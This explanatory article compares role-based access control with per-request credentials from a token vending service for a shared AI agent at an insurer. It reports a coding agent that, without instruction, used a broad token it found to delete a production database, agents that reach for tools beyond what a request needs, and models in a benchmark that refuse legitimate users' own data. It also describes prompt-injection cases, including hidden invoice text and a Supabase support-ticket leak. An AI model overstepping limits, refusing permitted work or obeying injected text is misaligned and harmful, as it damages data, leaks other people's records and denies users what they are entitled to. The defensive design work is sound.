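# Short-lived, context-scoped credentials versus role-based access control for AI agents

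## What are roles, tokens and agents, and how does an agent reach data?

Access control determines which people and programs may read or change which data. Companies commonly assign access by role, so an employee receives the permissions that go with a job and loses them on leaving it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to tools and data stores, and a company that deploys one must decide what it may access. The company can give the agent its own role, as it would an employee, or run a token vending service, which checks each request and issues a short-lived credential that gives access to only the data that request needs.

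Suppose an insurer has 200 claim handlers and 50,000 open claims, 250 per handler. Each handler may open only their own claims, or 0.5% of the files. The insurer runs one shared agent, a single deployed program that all 200 handlers use to ask questions, such as what a garage quoted for a repair or which of their claims are still waiting for a medical report. To answer, the agent has to read claim files, and something has to stop it from reading files that the handler asking may not open.

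### Identity and permission

A system makes two separate checks before it lets a person open a file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose terms are still in use, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any entity that can be granted access, either a person or an account that represents a program. A correct password authenticates handler 117, but it doesn't determine whether handler 117 is authorized to open claim 48213.

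Agents widen the gap between authentication and authorization because they make requests on behalf of someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a data store can identify exactly which agent sent a request and still be unable to determine whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person.

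The guiding rule of authorization is least privilege, which means that a user should have no more privilege than the job requires. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) divides applying the rule into identifying the user's job, working out the smallest set of privileges needed to do it, and confining the user to that set. This is fairly easy for handler 117, whose job is 250 claims that the insurer has on a list. It is harder for the shared agent because its job changes with every question.

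Programs had their own accounts, called service accounts, long before agents existed. The insurer's nightly billing run would have one. An administrator can read the billing code, see which tables it touches and grant access to those. Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources chosen in advance, whereas an agent turns a goal into calls when it receives the request, picks among its tools, and lets the results of one call influence the next. An administrator can still list the agent's tools in advance, but not the records it will ask for.

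### Roles

Commercial programs have limited what users can do according to their job function since at least the 1970s, each in its own way. Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave the practice a general model, which became role-based access control (RBAC). In this model, a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a procedure together with the data it works on, so "read savings file" is a transaction but "read" alone is not. A user can carry out a transaction only if they have an active role, an administrator has granted them that role, and the role includes the transaction.

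Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, restated the idea with sets, and this is the version most people now learn. There is a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P, where a permission is approval for a particular kind of access to one or more objects. Two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ U × R, which pairs users with roles
- PA ⊆ P × R, which pairs permissions with roles

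User assignment (UA) and permission assignment (PA) are both many-to-many relations. In each session, a user activates some or all of the roles that UA allows and has all the permissions that PA attaches to those roles. Users can get permissions only through roles.

At the insurer, U would contain the 200 handlers, R might contain "claim handler", "supervisor" and "auditor", and P would contain permissions such as "read claim file" and "approve payment". When a new handler starts, the administrator only has to add one pair to UA. Roles spread because they make such changes easy. A study of 28 organisations cited by Sandhu and colleagues found that a role's permissions change slowly while its membership changes often, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover.

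A role does not naturally specify which claims its holder may open. The model can accommodate this, since Sandhu and colleagues allow a permission as fine as one field of one record. But the insurer would then need 200 separate handler roles with 250 record permissions each, and would have to edit them every time a claim changed hands, losing the administrative simplicity that made roles attractive. NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, discusses the same difficulty in a hospital, where a doctor who opens a patient's chart must hold the role "doctor" and also be that patient's attending doctor. NIST points out that the 1992 rules are worded "only if", so a role is necessary for access but not necessarily sufficient, and designers may add further conditions at the moment of access. A check on individual records can therefore be added on top of roles without contradicting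 RBAC, but the model does not specify how to build one.

Two other models include such conditions. Attribute-based access control bases access on attributes of the person, the object, the action and the environment. For example, it might let a handler in the motor department read motor claims during working hours. Relationship-based access control bases access on a relationship between the person and the object, such as ownership or membership. The insurer's rule that handlers may open the claims on their list is an example.

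Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, and mentioned that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". In their model, each session belongs to one user throughout. If a shared agent logs in under its own account, the agent is that user, whichever of the 200 handlers typed the question.

### Tokens

A program proves it is allowed access by presenting a credential. The simplest kind is an API key, a long secret string that typically works until someone replaces it. A token is a credential with a time limit, and it often contains signed statements about who holds it and what it permits.

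Most tokens in everyday use are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard for using such tokens over the web, define one by the property that any party who possesses it can use it in any way that any other possessor can. A banknote works the same way. The client program puts the token in a header of its request, and the server that holds the data validates it and serves the request if the token is good. If the token has expired, the server answers with the error "invalid_token". If the token is genuine but does not reach far enough, the error is "insufficient_scope". Possession is the whole test, so a thief with a copy is as good as the owner until the token runs out. (Sender-constrained tokens, which also demand proof that the sender holds a particular key, close that gap.)

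The contents of a token often follow a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out. The format's name for a statement inside a token is a "claim", which is unlucky in an insurance example; "token claim" will keep the two apart. A small token for the insurer might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "insurer-token-service",
  "sub": "handler-117",
  "aud": "claims-database",
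  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is whoever made the token. The subject, `sub`, is the principal the statements are about. The audience, `aud`, names the intended recipient. Any other recipient must reject the token, so the insurer's payroll system could not accept this one. The expiry, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The database must refuse the token from that second on, though Jones and colleagues let implementers allow some leeway for clocks that disagree, "usually no more than a few minutes", which is a lot for a token meant to last five minutes.

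A signed token is sent as three blocks of characters separated by full stops: a header that names the signing method, the token claims, and a signature over both. The database checks the signature with a key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the expiry time. Signing does not hide the contents, so anyone who intercepts a token that is signed but not encrypted can decode it and read that handler 117 was using the claims database.

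The example identifies a handler and a database but no particular file. The insurer could add its own token claim, such as `"file": "48213"`. But under the standard, a recipient ignores token claims it does not understand unless the application requires otherwise. The added claim therefore has no effect until somebody programs the database, or a gateway in front of it, to check the claim and refuse access to any other file.

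### One question, step by step

Suppose handler 117 wants to know whether the insurer has approved the garage's estimate on claim 48213.

1. The handler signs in to the claims application, which authenticates the handler, and types the question.
2. The agent's host program, the ordinary code around the model, sends the model the question and a description of each available tool.
3. The model produces a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments: `read_claim`, number 48213. So far nothing has touched the data.
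4. The host program turns this text into a real request to the claims database and attaches a credential.
5. The database checks the credential and returns either the record or an error.
6. The host program adds the record to the model's input. The model then either produces another tool call, which takes the process back to step 3, or writes an answer.
7. The application shows the answer to the handler.

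The credential is used at steps 4 and 5, in an exchange between two pieces of conventional software, so it never needs to be in the model's input.

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that accepts or refuses each access. Along this path, it can be the host program, which can inspect the model's proposed call before sending anything, a gateway between the host and the database, or the database itself. A check in the host program covers only the calls that pass through it, so someone who steals the credential can bypass the check by contacting the database directly. The database can check every read, but it has only the information in the request and the credential. If the credential identifies "claims agent" and nothing more, the database cannot apply a rule about handler 117.

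One check per question is seldom enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws on complete mediation, an old principle related to least privilege that requires a check on every protected operation. Its example is an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant needs one permission to read the records and another to pass them to an outside processing service, because that discloses their contents. Sharing the draft with a second agent for review and delivering the final version also require their own permissions. The tool list at step 2 can't replace these checks, because it describes which tools the agent *can* call but not on whose behalf it may call them.

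### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers encountered the underlying hazard decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler there kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

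Every component had done what its programmers intended. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His colleagues first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a ticket for the billing file, which the user did not have.

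A shared agent with a broad account has the same problem as the compiler. If handler 117 mistypes a digit and asks about a colleague's claim by mistake, the agent will fetch it because the agent's account can open it.

An attacker can also use prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material an agent reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's scoring system will approve it for interview. At the insurer, a claimant could upload a garage invoice containing a request, in white type, for the address on another claim. That request would enter the model's input at step 6, alongside the handler's question.

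Developers can prevent older injection attacks by sending a database the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that it never executes the data as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model has no separate channels and predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not an access token) from all the text so far. Developers can mark untrusted passages, scan for attacks, or train models to give priority to genuine instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks.

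This is why the model cannot be its own enforcement point. The insurer could write into the agent's standing instructions that handlers may see only their own claims, and the model would usually comply. But the model reads that instruction in the same stream of text as the invoice, and an attacker can put instructions in an invoice. The model may also get a claim number wrong. An access rule has to give the same result however persuasive the surrounding text is, so David C wants "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" around the model, and Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as an input to an authorization decision that another component makes. With such a component in place, a successful injection can expose only the claims that the credential at step 4 opens, which at the insurer may be 50,000, 250, or one.

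## Why do role-based permissions fail when one agent serves many users?

The shared agent has one account, and so one set of permissions for the questions of all 200 handlers. Write P(u) for the set of claims that user u may read, and R for the set that the agent's role opens. If R leaves out any claim in P(u), the agent will fail on a question that u had every right to ask. So P(u) ⊆ R has to hold for every user, which means that R must contain the union of all the users' sets:

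R ⊇ P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ … ∪ P(uₙ)

A request from user u runs with access to R, all the claims that the agent's role can read. If P(u) is the set of claims u may read, the excess access is R \ P(u). If the question needs only a smaller set Q of u's own claims, then P(u) \ Q is excess too.

When handler 117 asks about claim 48213, the agent's role lets it read 50,000 claims. The handler may read 250 of them, and the question requires only one. The agent therefore has access to 49,750 claims that the handler may not read, and 249 that the handler may read but that are irrelevant to the question.

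The excess grows with the number of users. If n users have lists of equal length that don't overlap, each user is barred from 1 − 1/n of R, which is half for two users and 99.5% for 200. Adding a handler with 250 new claims increases the excess for every existing user by 250, even though their own permissions haven't changed. The same thing happens with actions. If supervisors start using the agent to approve payments, its role must include "approve payment", and the agent then holds that permission whenever it answers a handler's question or reads an invoice.

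If the insurer shrinks the role so that it never exceeds any user's rights, the role can contain at most the intersection of the P(u). That intersection is empty because no claim is on two handlers' lists. The union and the intersection are equal only when all users have the same rights.

In practice, the role is likely to grant more than the union of its users' permissions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limits a role to 10,240 characters of its own permission text plus up to 25 attached policies of 6,144 characters each, or 163,840 characters in all. A list of 50,000 five-digit claim numbers, with quotation marks and commas, takes 400,000 characters. The administrator will therefore write "the claims table", which also gives access to closed claims and anything added to the table later.

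Changing the role assignments doesn't help either. Theிsession's user is the agent, so the database must give the same answer about claim 48213 whether the agent is acting for handler 117 or handler 118. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), RBAC cannot express a rule that an agent may open a dataset "only when acting on behalf of a specific user within a specific workflow".

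An agent may use access it doesn't need even when no attacker is involved. *OverAct* (2026) tested this in 720 episodes, each with a request and a known minimum set of tools, by counting the tools an agent called beyond that minimum. In more than 90,000 runs with seven models, unnecessary access was widespread. It rose as requests became vaguer and as more tools were available, though less than in proportion to the number of tools. It changed little with the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The benchmark counts tools, not records, and is deliberately strict about what a request needs, so it can't be used to estimate how often the insurer's agent would open a colleague's claim. The results do suggest that a vague question such as "anything urgent today?" is riskier than a specific one such as "has the garage's estimate on 48213 been approved?"

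### A role for each handler, or for each claim

The most direct fix is for the insurer to replace the single role with 200 roles, one per handler. The agent would then take on handler 117's role whenever handler 117 asks something. This fits within the cloud limits, since 250 claim numbers need only about 2,000 characters. It also cuts the number of claims a request can reach from 50,000 to 250.

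Keeping a separate role for each handler takes constant maintenance. If each of the insurer's 200 handlers takes on two claims a day and closes two, the insurer has to make 800 role changes a day. A late change either locks a handler out of a new claim or leaves them with access to a closed one. Splitting roles by job also multiplies their number. An AWS guide to separating tenants (customers who share one software service) calculates the total as the number of role definitions times the number of tenants. By the same calculation, the insurer would need 600 roles if it wanted separate ones for reading files, writing letters and approving small payments. Tarr's *Isolating SaaS Tenants with Dynamically Generated IAM Policies* describes the result as hundreds of nearly identical policies that must all be updated whenever something changes, with more chances of a mistake that exposes data.

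If the agent's host program picks the role, it needs permission to take on any of the 200 roles, so its own standing identity can still reach all 50,000 claims, 250 at a time. Text in an invoice can't change the role as long as the host takes the handler's number from the sign-in, but a bug in the host or a thief with the host's credential can. To prevent this, the insurer needs a separate service that verifies which handler is asking before it hands over the role, which is already a good part of a token vending service.

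Creating a role for each claim would narrow access further, but it would require 50,000 roles. AWS allows 1,000 per account by default and 10,000 at most, after AWS (2026) doubled the maximum in May. The more basic problem, which would remain on a platform with no cap, is that a role with one holder and access to one record saves the administrator no work. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, explain that roles are appealing because they remove the need to map individual users directly to the access lists on individual resources. A role per claim brings that mapping back and adds the step of creating the role.

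Security engineers call this growth role explosion. Kuhn, who had helped to create the 1992 model, and his co-authors Coyne and Weil put a bound on it. If access depends on n yes-or-no conditions, a pure role system may need a separate role for every combination, up to 2ⁿ. At the insurer, the conditions might be whether it is working hours, whether a claim involves an injury, and whether the fraud team has frozen it. Ten such conditions give up to 1,024 roles, though many combinations never occur. If four of the ten rarely change and six change often, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil show that an organisation can build roles from the four and check the six by rule at the moment of access, which takes at most 16 roles and 64 rules. This works by moving the fast-changing conditions out of the roles. The claim a handler is asking about changes with every question, so it would also need to be checked by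 rule.

Companies accepted coarse roles for people because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "no one could re-provision a human principal for every task". An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can compute a permission set for each task, and coarse permissions are no longer a practical necessity. But computing permissions from the text doesn't establish whether the person who typed it is entitled to what they requested.

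### Filters in the agent's code

Many developers would keep the broad role and narrow each query instead. The host program adds a condition to what it sends the database:

```
SELECT * FROM claims
WHERE claim_no = 48213 AND handler_id = 117
```

If ordinary code builds this query and takes the number 117 from the sign-in, the model never writes the last condition, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't remove it.

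The filter has to be present and correct in every query. If the agent has separate tools for opening a claim, searching letters and exporting a monthly list, a developer who forgets the filter in the export tool exposes all 50,000 claims to every handler. If the insurer lets the model write its own queries to answer unusual questions, the model also writes the filter, and an attacker can try to prompt it to leave the filter out. The agent's credential still gives access to every claim, so anyone who steals it can run queries without the WHERE clause.

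AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls combining broad credentials with filters in the agent's code "a single point of failure", because one manipulated agent or one bug in the filtering logic exposes the full dataset. The guide still uses a filter for Amazon's document search service, where the permission system can't check which department's documents a query covers, so the agent's code adds the department to the query. For stricter separation, AWS advises a separate document collection for each department. A filter is reasonable as a second layer, or as a stopgap where the data store can't do the check.

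Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P*, a 2026 vulnerability report, describes a flaw in the software of Supabase, a company that provides hosted databases. A model found the flaw, but no agent caused it. It was in a web page where administrators browse tables. The page's code made filter values safe before putting them into a WHERE clause, except for values in one format, which it left unchanged. The queries ran over a connection with elevated rights, so this one gap let an attacker prepare a link that would run commands of their choice on the database as soon as a signed-in administrator opened it. If the connection had been able to read only one table, the same bug would have exposed only that table.

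### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to show handlers only their own claims. The model then does the filtering itself, so prompt injection can bypass the rule. Researchers have now measured how well models do this filtering.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well 26 models guarded a confidential resource, such as a salary database, when only some users were allowed information from it. Simulated users questioned each model over several rounds, and some falsely claimed authorisation or tried role-play. The researchers scored each model out of 100 on privacy (withholding information from users without permission) and on utility (helping users with permission).

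| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two models with almost perfect privacy scores got them largely by refusing too many requests. An insurer that used one of them as its guard would get complaints from claims handlers that the agent won't show them their own files. GLM-5.3 balanced privacy and access much better. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a single test question may still leak information in a long conversation.

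The test is harder than the insurer's situation in one respect, because the researchers put all users' messages into one stream, whereas each handler would normally have a private session. They did this because the interfaces had no separate channel for each user. The users were also simulated. Even so, a better score would not be enough, because an access rule also has to hold against attacks that no benchmark includes. Yang and colleagues recommend external authorization checks over "prompt-only enforcement". Ibrahim and Li (2026), who approach the problem through design in *Overlaying Governance*, agree and want least privilege built into the system so that it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

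### One name in the logs

Suppose a claimant complains that someone at the insurer has been reading her file. The database log shows that "claims-agent" opened it eleven times last month, but the same name would appear whichever of the 200 handlers was using the agent.

Filters and prompts don't help the database log identify which handler made a request, because the agent still connects under its own account. The insurer can try to match the log against the application's record of who asked what, but when many handlers are working at once, the time of a query may match several of their requests. The application's record is also kept by the agent's own host, so it may be unreliable if the host caused the problem. Ordinary monitoring is less effective too, because opening 2,000 files in a day would stand out for one handler but may be normal for an agent that serves 200 people.

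For much the same reason, security staff have long told people not to share passwords. NIST, writing about agents in 2026, says credential sharing violates a core principle of identity management, which is accountability through verifying both who is completing a transaction and what they are allowed to do.

Letting the agent log in as the handler creates the opposite gap in the log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes systems whose logs don't distinguish an agent's call on a user's behalf from the user's own action. If the agent misread a question and opened the wrong file, the log would show that handler 117 had opened it. The paper proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that the log can record both. A role per handler would partly solve the insurer's problem, since the log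 would at least record the role.

### What roles still do well

Roles are still useful, mainly because an auditor can quickly find out who can do what. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil contrast this with purely attribute-based systems, which are easy to set up but hard to review. To find one employee's permissions, the auditor may have to run a large set of rules in the exact order the system applies them. In 2011 NIST publicised an estimate that its RBAC research had saved industry $1.1 billion. The estimate came from an economic analysis that NIST itself had commissioned from RTI International, a research institute, but companies would hardly have adopted roles so widely if they had no practical value.

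A role can still determine who may use a shared agent at all. In AWS's example, employees in Sales and Finance share an assistant, and the platform checks the department in each employee's signed token before any of the agent's code runs. Anyone from another department gets an error. In the same way, the insurer could admit people with the role "claim handler" and turn away the catering staff.

Roles are also enough when everybody who uses the agent has the same rights. The union then equals each P(u), and R \ P(u) is empty. For example, an agent that answers questions from the staff handbook needs only a role that can read the handbook. If users fall into a few groups whose members have the same rights, the company can run one agent per group. This is feasible with two departments but impractical with 200 handlers.

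Some designers keep RBAC for agents and add limits around it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system in which teams write their own roles across several tools. One role for network engineers lets an agent query only data centres whose names begin with dc1, dc2 or dc3. The system also caps the permissions an inherited role can grant, limits how often an agent may use each tool, and pauses for human review. This suits teams whose boundaries follow a naming pattern and whose members may all see the same things. The insurer meets neither condition, because claims 48213 and 48214 may belong to different handlers, and both may be reassigned by tomorrow.

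Roles still work if each request carries the user's own rights. In the AWS example, the agent's account can't read the customer table. For each request, the agent presents the employee's signed token and receives temporary credentials marked with the employee's department, and the permission system checks that mark against the data. For customer records held at Salesforce, an outside provider of sales software, the agent obtains a token for that employee, and Salesforce applies its existing sharing rules. Role assignments can stay as they are. Ibrahim and Li's framework takes the same approach. It adds a delegation layer on top of a company's existing rules and allows an action only if both the layer and the rules permit it.

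### How much of the fault is RBAC's?

The insurer has this problem because it assigns permissions by job and its agent uses one identity for every user. Changing these one at a time shows what each contributes.

| Identity in the credential | Rule that the database applies | Claims open to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Role only | 50,000 |
| The agent | Role, plus a check of the claim's assigned users | 50,000 |
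| Handler 117 | General "claim handler" role only | 50,000 |
| Handler 117 | Role, plus a check of the handler's list | 250 |
| Handler 117, for this one request | Role, list and the claim named in the request | 1 |

The second row shows that replacing RBAC with a newer access control system would achieve nothing if the agent kept its standing identity. A relationship-based rule can check whether a claim is assigned to the user requesting it. But if that user is the agent, the insurer has to assign it all 50,000 claims so that it can do its job. An attribute-based rule has the same problem, because the agent's attributes don't change when a different handler uses it. Most of the excess access therefore comes from the standing identity.

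The failure in the third row is due to RBAC. A general role doesn't distinguish one handler's claims from another's, so telling the database that the user is a claim handler doesn't help unless the credential also identifies which handler and the database checks the list of that handler's claims. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil offer a version of RBAC that adds this kind of check. A request gets only the permissions that both the active roles and the additional rules allow, so the rules can only reduce what the roles permit.

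The last step, from 250 claims to one, goes beyond what a role is for. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions ought to vary with the user, the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. They recommend roles for broad entitlements and narrower mechanisms for individual calls. That seems right for the insurer too, because the "claim handler" role is meant to define who may work on claims, not which file someone needs at a particular moment.

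### Two cases of credentials that opened too much

Most published accounts of agents with over-broad credentials involve a developer working with a coding agent, as do the two cases here. These cases are therefore evidence about excess access in general, not about an agent that holds the combined permissions of many users. The useful question in each case is whether a narrower credential would have changed the outcome.

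In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a database hosted with Supabase, summarised in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025). A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that links agents to tools under a common standard. Its key is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about who may see which rows. One ticket, written by an attacker posing as a customer, contains instructions. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and copies the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

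Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer has reported such a leak, and that MCP does not bypass the row rules, though a server may run at a higher privilege, as this one did. The two accounts are compatible because the rules were in force but didn't apply to the assistant's key. Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to spot dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it, and the company now advises keeping agents away from production data.

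A credential limited to the support tickets would have prevented the theft of the access tokens by keeping the private table out of reach. One limited to the developer's own rights would have changed nothing, because the developer already had full access to the database. Even with access only to the tickets, the agent could still have followed the attacker's text and copied other customers' tickets into the attacker's own, unless the credential was also read-only. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have blocked the route by which the data left. He still considers a read-only connection very risky.

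The second case involved no attacker. In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, which was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a long-lived token on the developer's machine and used it. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Railway recovered the data.

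The customer says the developer had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the most access. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. A token limited to the production project might not have, because these scopes, as he describes them, restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing domains needs a limit on operations, so that it can change domains and do nothing else.

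The token's lifetime also mattered. If it had expired an hour after the developer finished with the domains, an agent that found it later couldn't have used it. Railway (2026) responded by delaying deletions made through its API, which had been immediate, by 48 hours so that users could undo them, as its dashboard already did. The delay protects customers from deletions whatever token an agent finds, but it doesn't limit a token's scope or lifetime, and it wouldn't help the insurer when a handler has read the wrong file.

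## How does a token vending service issue a token for one request?

When handler 117 asks about the garage's estimate, the token vending service must give the agent a credential that grants access only to claim 48213. The service is ordinary code, with no language model in it.

### From phone apps to shared tables

AWS (2011) used the name "token vending machine" for a program that gave phone apps temporary credentials for using Amazon's storage and database services. Barr explains in *Updated Mobile SDKs for AWS* that developers had been building a permanent key into the app, which they couldn't replace without updating every installed copy. With a vending machine, the permanent key stayed on the developer's server, and the app requested a temporary credential from the server when it needed one. Amazon supplied one version that registered only the device and another that required the user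 to log in.

AWS also recommended a second method for phone apps, web identity federation, which doesn't require the developer to run a server. The user signs in with a provider such as Google or Facebook. The app sends the provider's signed token directly to Amazon's credential issuer, the Security Token Service (STS), and receives a temporary credential. Agent designs now use both methods, which differ in what an attacker gains by taking over the agent.

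Companies that sell software over the web often store all their customers' records in one table, and they adopted the vending machine to keep each customer's data separate. Tarr writes one policy template with blanks for the table and the customer, which avoids writing a nearly identical policy for each customer. When a request arrives, the vending machine verifies the request's signed token, reads the customer's name from it and fills in the blanks. It then sends the finished policy to STS and returns the resulting credential to the application.

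The finished policy exists only for that call, so a company with 1,000 customers maintains one template. AWS's *Scaling and managing pool isolation policies* warns that the company becomes responsible for making sure its templates separate customers. A mistake in a template could affect every customer. Hany and Schmitz, in *Applying Dynamically Generated Isolation Policies in SaaS Environments*, therefore recommend code review for templates and number each version so the company can return to an earlier one by changing one setting.

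In these designs the vending machine is a library that runs inside the application. *Implement SaaS tenant isolation for Amazon S3*, by Ward, Davis and Periyathambi, includes a sample of this design. The application can assume a role that lets it read, write and delete every customer's files, and the library narrows those permissions for each request. To keep the demonstration short, the sample takes the customer's name from a plain field in the request, so anyone who changes the field gets a credential for a different customer. In real use the name would normally come from a signed token, and according to its documentation, the sample needs more security testing before production.

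Building the vending service as a library is reasonable when the company's own programmers wrote all the code that runs alongside it. This is riskier in an agent's host program, because some agents run code written by the model, which could request the role without narrowing its permissions. The insurer should run the vending service as a separate program with its own account.

### The steps for one question

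Suppose the insurer does this and keeps its claims in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Handler 117 has claim 48213 open and asks whether the insurer has approved the garage's estimate.

1. The claims application sends the vending service two things: the signed token that the handler received at sign-in, and the number of the open claim. The service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It now holds a verified user, handler 117, and files the request under a random reference. The agent's host program receives only the question and that reference.
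2. The model produces a call to `read_claim`. The host program sends the reference to the vending service and proves its own workload identity, which is a verifiable identity for a running program. The service now holds the names of both the person and the agent. The host program still has no credential for the database.
3. The service fixes the record. It uses the claim number that came from the application, 48213, and ignores the number in the model's tool call, which the model may have copied from an invoice.
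4. The service looks up 48213 in the insurer's list of assignments. If the claim belongs to handler 118, the service returns an error and never requests a credential.
5. The service writes 48213 into a policy template. It now holds a finished policy, but the policy is only text and doesn't open anything yet.
6. The service sends STS the policy, its own credential and the name of a role that can read the claims table. STS returns a temporary credential, which consists of a key identifier, a secret key and a session token. The service passes all three to the host program.
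7. The host program uses the credential to sign a query for claim 48213. AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), compares the claim number in the query with the one in the policy. They match, so DynamoDB returns the record, and the host program adds it to the model's input. A query for 48214 would produce an error.
8. The vending service logs the handler, the agent, the claim, the time and the template version. AWS's log shows the name of the session that made the query. The vending service chose that name when it requested the credential, so it can include the handler's number and the request reference.

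The model receives only the question, the tool descriptions and, at the end, the record. The host program can read one claim until the credential expires.

Checking the assignment list keeps handler 117's requests away from a colleague's claims, but a line in an invoice could still steer the agent to one of the handler's other 249 claims. Taking the claim number from the application rather than from the model prevents this. If the handler has no claim open and types a number, the service may have to take it from the model's tool call, and the assignment list then becomes the main safeguard.

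The vending service can obtain a credential for any of the 50,000 claims, although its own account doesn't need permission to read the table. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that a program that takes on a role gives up its own permissions and receives the role's instead. The administrator therefore only has to let the service take on the role that reads claims. Someone who took over the service could still request one claim after another, so the insurer has to protect the service carefully. That should be easier than protecting the agent, because the service is small, runs fixed code and never reads invoices.

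Each request adds a call to STS. Hany and Schmitz suggest saving credentials and reusing them until they expire, with a separate credential for each customer. The insurer would have to save a separate credential for each combination of handler and claim. If it saved them by claim alone, handler 118 could receive a credential issued to handler 117 without being checked against the assignment list.

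### Session policies

STS issues temporary credentials for a role, and the role that reads claims covers the whole table. One way to narrow the credential is to send a session policy along with the request. AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* defines the result as an intersection. If R is the set of permissions in the role and S is the set in the session policy, the credential has the permissions

E = R ∩ S

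A session policy can take permissions away from the role but can't add any. If the insurer's template mistakenly included permission to delete claims, the credential still couldn't delete anything, because the role can only read.

For claim 48213, the finished session policy might look like this:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-2:111122223333:table/Claims",
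    "Action": ["dynamodb:Query", "dynamodb:GetItem"],
    "Condition": {
      "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
        "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["48213"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The policy permits two read operations on the Claims table, with one condition on `dynamodb:LeadingKeys`. This refers to the partition key, the field DynamoDB uses to group items, which in this table is the claim number. If the insurer stores letters and estimates as separate items under the same claim number, the credential gives access to those too.

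The policy condition needs `ForAllValues`, which requires every partition key in the request to be on the allowed list. However, the condition is also true when a request contains no partition key, because there is no key to fail the test. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* warns about this case in any statement that grants access. DynamoDB's Scan operation reads a whole table without naming a key, so AWS's *Using IAM policy conditions for fine-grained access control* leaves Scan out of policies that depend on the partition key.

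Tarr's example shows why the role has to be narrow as well. His template permits every DynamoDB operation on condition that the partition key matches the customer, so on its own it would permit a scan of everyone's records. The role permits only four operations, and Scan isn't one of them. Together, they allow only those four operations and limit item reads to the customer's own records. An administrator who later added Scan to the role for another purpose would expose every customer's data, even if the template stayed the same.

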